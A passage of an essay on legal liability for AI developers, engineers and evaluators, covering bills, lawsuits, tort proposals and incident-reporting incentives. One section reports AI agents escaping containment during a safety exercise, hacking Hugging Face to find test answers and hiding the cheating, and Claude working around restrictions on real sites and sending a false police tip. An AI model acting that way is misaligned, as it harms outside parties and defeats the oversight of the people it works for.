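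The National Law Review reported that Tennessee State Senator Becky Massey's bill, SB 1493, would make it a felony for a developer to "knowingly train" AI to encourage suicide or homicide, or to simulate a human being in appearance, voice or mannerisms. Most commercial chatbots already imitate human conversation. Since the offence is training the model, the engineers who do the training would be closest to it.

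### Lawsuits that name executives

Private plaintiffs have already tried to hold AI executives personally liable. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google and Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to continue, including a claim that Google was liable as a component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the founders were personally liable.

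Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their complaint alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test a model before its release. That allegation matters because American courts usually hold an executive liable for harm the company caused only if the plaintiff shows that the executive took part in the wrongdoing. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, and as of early 2026 no court had decided whether Altman could owe damages.

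The Raines also listed unnamed employees as defendants. California plaintiffs often do this so they can add people later, and it doesn't mean they have anyone in mind. But an engineer on the team could reasonably wonder whether they were one of those employees, and would learn that emails about rushed tests can become evidence. A company would normally pay for its employees' defence, as the University of California did for Harran, but the employees would still spend years in litigation.

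### When a model breaks into someone else's system

In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sanders's office.

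Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and internal work, its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that one version sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police marked it as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

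Prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone of hacking over either incident. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and an engineer who starts a test in a closed environment does not intend the agent to break out. An engineer who ran the same test again after learning what had happened would look much more careless, but carelessness does not meet the intent requirement. A company whose systems were damaged would have a better chance with a civil claim for negligence. It would probably sue the developer, which has more money than any engineer and is usually liable for what its staff do at work.

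An engineer would be in a much worse position under the Sanders-Casar bill. An agent that had hacked another company would have displayed one of the traits the bill lists. Anyone who knew this and kept developing the agent could be prosecuted, even if it never escaped again.

The state laws would not clearly require a report of such incidents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what counts as a critical safety incident in New York. The list includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents hid their cheating during a safety exercise, so whether that counts depends on the purpose of the exercise and how much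 risk it revealed. A false tip that police treated as spam almost certainly does not count.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. In October, The Next Web had reported that some lawyers thought a research exemption put the companies' tests outside the AI Act. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The companies can argue that they never meant to test on real websites, and the Commission can reply that their agents were on them anyway. If the Commission wins, the company, rather than any individual, pays the fine.

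### Outside evaluators

People who test AI models without the developer's help face the same legal problems as other security researchers, and their main problem is usually the contract. Terms of service often forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which testers have to do to find out whether the safeguards work. The developer can close a tester's account, which may prevent the tester from finishing or repeating the study.

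*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research and to protect researchers from losing their accounts. The first promise alone would not help a graduate student who lost access in the middle of a project. The US government has done less for these researchers than for people who test devices. In October 2024 it refused a copyright exemption for research on generative AI, mainly because the obstacles came from companies' terms rather than from the ban on bypassing digital locks.

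Testing a model for knowledge of nuclear weapons carries a more serious risk, because it is unsettled whether the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules apply to private work. An evaluator who gets a model to describe a bomb may not know whether the answer is accurate, and asking an expert to check it could mean passing on Restricted Data. Developers can work with government laboratories on these tests, but academics would find that much harder to arrange.

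Some evaluators can now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

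Such agreements largely remove the risk of a hacking claim, as long as evaluators stay within the agreed scope. But evaluators who have access to company secrets could face a claim for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets if they reveal too much. Their personal risk depends on whether they sign the confidentiality terms themselves and whether anyone has promised to pay their legal costs. The agreements also cover very few people, and independent testers without one still depend on the developer's terms of service.

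Rep. Trahan's office included a definition of "independent verification organization" in its summary of the June 2026 House draft, so a federal law could eventually give some outside evaluators an official role. New York dropped outside audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState.

### Staff who speak up

Whistleblower laws bar employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an unrelated product may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

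California legislators removed contractors from these protections, according to the Assembly's analysis, so a METR employee working as an evaluator inside Anthropic probably does not qualify. The final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of AI Act breaches.

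Private contracts, as well as laws, can keep people quiet by threatening them with financial loss. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which could cost them as much as a large fine. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it in May of that year.

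### Export controls and trade secrets

Under current law, AI staff face the clearest risk of prison from export control violations. The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years for a wilful violation, the same maximum that Sanders and Casar propose. The rule on deemed exports applies to conversations with foreign colleagues in a company office as well as in a university laboratory. The exemption for published research protects AI staff less than academics, because AI companies keep much of their work secret.

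Since October 2022, US rules have also restricted what Americans may do to help produce advanced chips in China. Within days, ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-manufacturing machines, told its US staff to stop serving customers there, so those employees had little chance to decide for themselves how much personal risk to accept. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would go further and bar Americans from advancing AI in China.

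In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. Ding secretly copied the files while pursuing ventures in China, so the verdict gives engineers who publish with permission little reason to worry. It may worry someone who wants to take internal documents to a journalist or regulator, even though US law protects confidential disclosures of suspected crimes to officials.

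### No survey of AI researchers

No survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether fear of personal liability has changed their work. The closest evidence comes from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024), an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against critics. All 13 signatories were current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They probably feared their employer rather than prosecution.

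In September 2026, by contrast, several current employees publicly supported the Sanders-Casar bill, although it could send people in their profession to prison. Cappelletti quotes two of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. Both were apparently more worried about the technology than about the bill's penalties. A few volunteers cannot show what most AI staff think, and colleagues who fear the bill have less reason to say so to a reporter.

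## What the record predicts for AI developer liability

Nobody has surveyed AI researchers about fear of liability, so any forecast of how they would respond has to rely on evidence from older fields. Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed several forms of AI liability, and the record suggests a different response to each. The confidence ratings in the table are judgements about how well the evidence isolates the response to liability and how far it applies to AI.

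| Form of liability | Likely response | Evidence behind it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear duty on named managers, with safety work that the employer pays for | More care and little lost research | Protective-clothing violations fell at UCLA after new inspections and spending, with no clear fall in publications. Most British banks reported better behaviour under a similar regime. | Moderate for more care, low for fewer accidents |
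| A vague criminal duty on individual researchers | People drop lawful work close to the line, and some hide findings | Biologists destroyed cultures, cryptographers held back papers, and scientists of Chinese descent considered avoiding federal grants. | High for the direction, low for the size |
| A licence to work | Slower and costlier research; some laboratories leave | Many US laboratories let their registration for dangerous pathogens lapse, though the field as a whole grew. | High for cost, moderate for who leaves |
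| Controls based on nationality | Fewer foreign colleagues, including lawful ones, and some departures | Joint papers and citations fell among US life scientists with Chinese partners after 2018. | High for collaboration, low for departures |
| Liability on the company alone | Safer products and slower releases; lawyers, rather than staff, decide what stops | Medical device makers kept patenting during mass litigation, but DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. | Moderate for ordinary harms, low for catastrophes |
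| A safe harbour for evaluators | More testing and more reported flaws, if it also covers contract claims and lost accounts | Security researchers still described serious legal risk after partial reforms. | Low |

The rating for named managers is only moderate because UCLA brought in inspections, spent heavily and answered a prosecution over the same few years. AI companies have already agreed to similar measures. In late September 2026 the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord that asks each company for internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A law could make a named manager responsible for each part and require the company to fund the work.

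The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced at about the same time, comes closer to a vague criminal duty. In *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a news report from Taiwan, 葉 (2026) reports that the bill would amend the main US anti-hacking law. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Every frontier developer now knows its agents could hack, so a case would depend on what counts as reasonable. Murphy said executives could go to jail. Engineers could not tell in advance whether their precautions were enough, and Calfee and Craswell's analysis predicts that they will be too cautious if they also think prosecution is likely.

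Fear of personal liability would reduce particular kinds of AI research, such as training a model to hack in order to test defences against it, but it probably would not shrink the field as a whole. Biodefence research grew once federal money arrived, despite new prison terms, and AI has far more money.

### What it costs to report a near miss

Opponents of liability also warn that it would make people hide hazards. This matters because developers learn a great deal from near misses, in which something goes wrong but does little damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer's test agent breaks out of its closed environment and harms nobody. If the engineer keeps quiet, the chance of a $500,000 personal penalty is 1%, because someone may find out anyway. Reporting the escape raises that chance to 5%, and the expected penalty from $5,000 to $25,000.

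Legislators can close that gap by punishing silence, protecting people who report, or both. The table continues the invented example.

| Rule | Expected penalty for reporting | Expected penalty for silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $25,000 | $5,000 | Silence, by $20,000 |
| Extra $300,000 penalty for silence; 10% chance that the concealment comes to light | $25,000 | $35,000 | Reporting, by $10,000 |
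| Same penalty; 2% chance | $25,000 | $11,000 | Silence, by $14,000 |
| Penalty for people who report cut to $100,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | No difference |
| Both measures; 2% chance | $5,000 | $11,000 | Reporting, by $6,000 |

Penalizing people for hiding incidents works only if hidden incidents are often discovered. The extra penalty has to exceed $200,000 if the chance of discovery is 10%, and $1 million if it is 2%. Protecting people who report incidents works however often hidden ones are discovered, but it also reduces the penalty for an engineer who carelessly caused the incident they report.

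The cost of reporting may be higher than $20,000 because a report also creates knowledge, which prosecutors have to prove in a hacking case. In an interview for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company to have such an incident could claim ignorance. On that view, an internal report makes the next breakout look much worse. If the report added two percentage points to the engineer's chance of a penalty, reporting would cost $30,000.

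Insurance does not reliably solve this problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that critics have found insurers encouraging customers to hide information to avoid liability. A better solution is to take the decision about disclosure away from the engineer. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 to require developers to disclose incident logs to third parties. If outsiders saw every log, they would almost always discover concealment, and a penalty for silence of little more than $20,000 would be enough to deter it. Chemistry laboratories have no equivalent, because their glassware does not record what happens in it.

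### The case for making companies pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made a detailed case for holding AI companies liable. The proposal does not depend on personal liability for researchers.

1. Training and releasing frontier models puts strangers at risk, and developers do not bear that risk themselves.
2. A duty to take reasonable care would not correct this, because courts would ask only whether a company had followed well-established safety practices. Companies should pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, a rule called strict liability.
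3. Ordinary damages cannot deter catastrophes, because no company could pay for one.
4. When a small accident shows that a catastrophe could easily have happened, courts should therefore add punitive damages, which exceed the victims' actual losses.

One reply to the claim about strangers is that customers already push developers towards safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build on a provider's AI and bear safety costs of their own. They will pay more for a safer model, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, accepts that customers can go elsewhere, but points out that third parties, such as a person whose identity is stolen by someone else's agent, have no subscription to cancel.

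Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts already apply strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Extending it to software would be a large step, but Weil thinks it is necessary because courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After an accident involving a large car, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. Weil likewise expects courts to check a company's safety techniques without asking whether it should have built the model.

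Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law for AI, because norms about the technology are still forming, as Weil notes in reply. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, Frazier nonetheless describes reasonable care as a flexible standard that accounts for foreseeable risks, the gravity of the harm and the burden of precautions. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites some precedent for applying the standard strictly, a 1932 ruling that a tugboat owner should have carried a working radio receiver even though most tugboats did not. But radios were cheap and already existed, and a judge would find it much harder to say that a company should not have trained a model at all.

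In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) illustrates punitive damages with an AI system that deceives people into joining a drug trial. If 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests diverting part of such awards into an AI safety fund.

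The award depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. An estimate of 0.02% would lead to an award of $200 million, and an estimate of 2% to $20 billion, which Trout considers the upper limit of commercial insurance for one company. Weil replies that any safety policy depends on such an estimate, and that a jury has seen how the system failed, whereas a regulator must guess beforehand. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation, but it is less reassuring to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the possible award varies a hundredfold.

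Existing law is another obstacle, because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the ordinary damages. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil argues that state courts could change these rules, but wants legislators to act first because lawsuits move too slowly to guide companies before they release their models.

A developer would also pay the $2 billion only if a revealing accident happened. If one such release in ten led to an accident, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk valued at $2 billion. Weil concedes that liability works poorly if such accidents are unlikely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. The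 proposed remedy is to base punitive damages heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one, which would require another difficult estimate.

Several bills would make AI companies easier to sue. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make a developer pay when its AI does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, as long as neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Hawley and Durbin would classify AI systems as products, so that victims could use product liability law (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

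If these laws changed what researchers do, they would do so mostly through employers. A company facing a $2 billion award would probably add tests, delay releases and decline some projects, and its engineers would follow those decisions whether or not they feared personal liability. The medical device record suggests that such companies would keep innovating, though device makers don't face claims of this size.

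### The case for making executives answer personally

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded a hair supplement company and invests in Anthropic and xAI, wants leaders to face consequences as well. *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) argues that AI executives can earn billions from risky decisions while their companies pay the penalties, which are often a small fraction of turnover. In Tsetis's experience, personal exposure makes leaders worry about hazards that are not on any checklist. Tsetis would punish only leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, severely underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, would rely on existing criminal negligence law and expects state prosecutors to do more than the federal Justice Department.

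The point about company fines is strong because California's maximum is small next to a large developer's revenue. The evidence that personal liability makes leaders more careful is weaker, and consists mainly of Tsetis's own experience and what British banks told their regulator.

Punishing leaders only for what they knew also gives them a reason not to find out. Tsetis expects the opposite, that leaders who face liability would make sure they heard about problems early. The outcome could depend on the law's wording. The Hawley-Murphy bill would cover developers who "should have known", which would remove the incentive to stay ignorant but make the standard vaguer. A narrower rule could require a named executive to read and sign specified safety reports. Prosecutors could then prove that a signature was missing without having to prove what the executive was thinking.

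*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a tougher approach, in which developers whose agents cause large-scale harm commit a crime even without intent or carelessness. Some countries treat chemical pollution this way. The paper also acknowledges that researchers may already be trying to reach the required safety levels. If so, the threat of prison cannot produce precautions that nobody has invented. Developers could then avoid prison only by building less, which people who want AI development to slow down would consider a success.

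Choosing whom to punish would also be difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, companies that build on their models, and users share responsibility. Prosecutors would probably charge people whose names appear on documents, and engineers might then avoid signing anything.

### The case against liability

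Liability could stop safety research before it stops commercial development. Safety researchers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in models, so a law against creating a model that hacks would apply to them as well as to a careless company. They may also gain little from this work, so a small legal risk can be enough to make them stop. Some security researchers have dropped projects because they feared legal consequences.

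Weil (2025) calls the fear of chilled innovation "overstated", because AI is valuable enough to attract investment even if developers pay for the harm they cause. This is convincing for commercial chatbots, but less so for a safety test that may earn nothing for the people who run it. *Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes judging developers partly by their systems' documented safety features, argues that predictable benchmarks reduce the risk for developers who act in good faith. The record only partly supports this. Daniel Bernstein kept limiting his cryptographic work after the government relaxed its rules, so clear rules may take years to restore confidence.

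Vague standards of care can make companies too cautious, because they cannot predict what a court will consider careful enough. Strict liability would remove that source of uncertainty, since a court would not ask how careful the company was. Unpredictable punitive damages would bring some uncertainty back.

Other opponents fear that liability would drive AI development abroad. At the Senate hearing, Republicans including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Weil (2024) concedes that liability alone cannot solve this problem. A treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's court judgments would help, but Weil doubts it is feasible.

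Personal liability for researchers is more likely than company liability to cause relocation, particularly if it applies in only one country. American victims can usually still sue a company that moves its laboratory abroad but keeps selling to Americans. A criminal ban on developing certain models mainly affects the people doing the work, who may be able to avoid it by working elsewhere. Some British security firms already send sensitive work through countries with clearer laws.

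Frazier also worries that a patchwork of state rules would disadvantage smaller developers. Weil (2025) answers that strict liability has no compliance rules that could vary between states, because a company pays for the harm it causes. Lawyers and insurance still cost a small company a larger share of its income. Many laboratories stopped working on dangerous pathogens partly because of the cost of security.

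Unpayable damages could instead favour small companies, which have few assets to lose. Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion claim. On mid-2025 figures, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, several startups probably could not, and it was uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic could. Those finances have since changed greatly. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A $20 billion claim would now seriously deter the largest developers but probably not bankrupt them.

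Compulsory insurance would make small companies take the risk into account too. Weil (2024) proposes requiring coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor set aside enough money could not release its model. Insurers would in effect be granting licences, which smaller companies would probably struggle most to get. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance is unlikely to work without liability.

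According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so developers could not simply extend their current coverage. Trout recommends a compulsory scheme run by one specialist insurer, ideally owned by the companies it covers. The insurer could inspect its members, but a government would have to stop those members from using it to keep competitors out.

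Some proposals would reduce liability in return for good behaviour. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting participating developers from civil claims when users cause harm by misusing the developers' models. A weaker version would let courts presume the developer was not at fault unless the victim proved otherwise. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model supports the weaker version here, since few people would want carelessly developed models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

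### How AI differs from the older fields

Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, whereas hundreds of American facilities have registered to hold dangerous pathogens. Regulators could therefore inspect every AI company often, which would make punishment more certain and a duty on named managers more promising. But one company's lawyers can make decisions for thousands of engineers, so a single cautious interpretation of the law could stop more work than it would at a university.

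Large AI developers can also pay for lawyers and civil damages far more easily than most universities can, so civil liability should frighten an AI engineer less than a university chemist. Some fear would remain, since military doctors appear to order extra tests even though the government pays the damages. Employers can do little about the threat of prison, and outside evaluators may have nobody to pay their lawyers or damages. Vague criminal laws would therefore affect outside evaluators more than staff, even though the staff build the models.

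Competition between developers weakens any rule that binds only some of them. Gan models three laboratories racing towards AI that surpasses human experts. In the main scenario, each puts half of its computing power into improving its models, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure that Gan assumes rather than estimates. If one laboratory almost stops this research, its rivals cut their share only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three follow the same limit, the risk falls to about 6%. One laboratory's restraint achieves only 27% of the reduction from a shared limit.

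The chemists at the University of California did not compete in this way, so their record probably overstates how much a duty on one AI company would improve safety. Liability would work better if it applied to every competitor, and companies would also have less reason to resist it. A duty to devote more resources to safety would still leave much of the danger. In Gan's model, when every laboratory must devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times as much as before, the risk falls only to about 54%, partly because the laboratories also put more into capability research.

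Safety and capability work are also harder to separate in AI than in chemistry. A chemistry professor can buy lab coats without changing an experiment, but AI safety research uses the same chips as capability research and often the same people. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably has probably made it both safer and more useful. A threat of liability that makes engineers avoid powerful models would therefore reduce safety research too. For this reason, vague duties on individual researchers look worse in AI than in the older fields, and the case for a safe harbour is stronger.

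The harm from AI could also exceed any penalty, which weakens every form of liability for catastrophes and is why Weil wants punitive damages after near misses. Harm on that scale may also make some lost research worth accepting. Like an overcautious chemist, an overcautious AI developer may deprive society of something useful, but the developer's caution may also prevent a disaster.

AI models now do much of the research. Kokotajlo told senators that AI writes almost all the code at leading companies. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at the same hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in reports of the Hugging Face break-in would make them read like a criminal indictment. But no employee intended the break-in, so laws that require intent apply to fewer people than they would if humans had done the work.

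The threat of prison does not deter an AI agent, so the law can make agents more careful only through the people who set their limits and check their work. If one of those people refuses a project, a colleague with a team of agents may finish it, so fear should reduce AI research less than it reduced work in fields that depended on a few specialists. A manager responsible for a thousand agents cannot read everything they produce, and a duty to answer for all of it would lead some managers to refuse and others to sign without checking. One person could realistically fulfil a duty to keep specific controls running, such as monitoring and a way to stop the agents.
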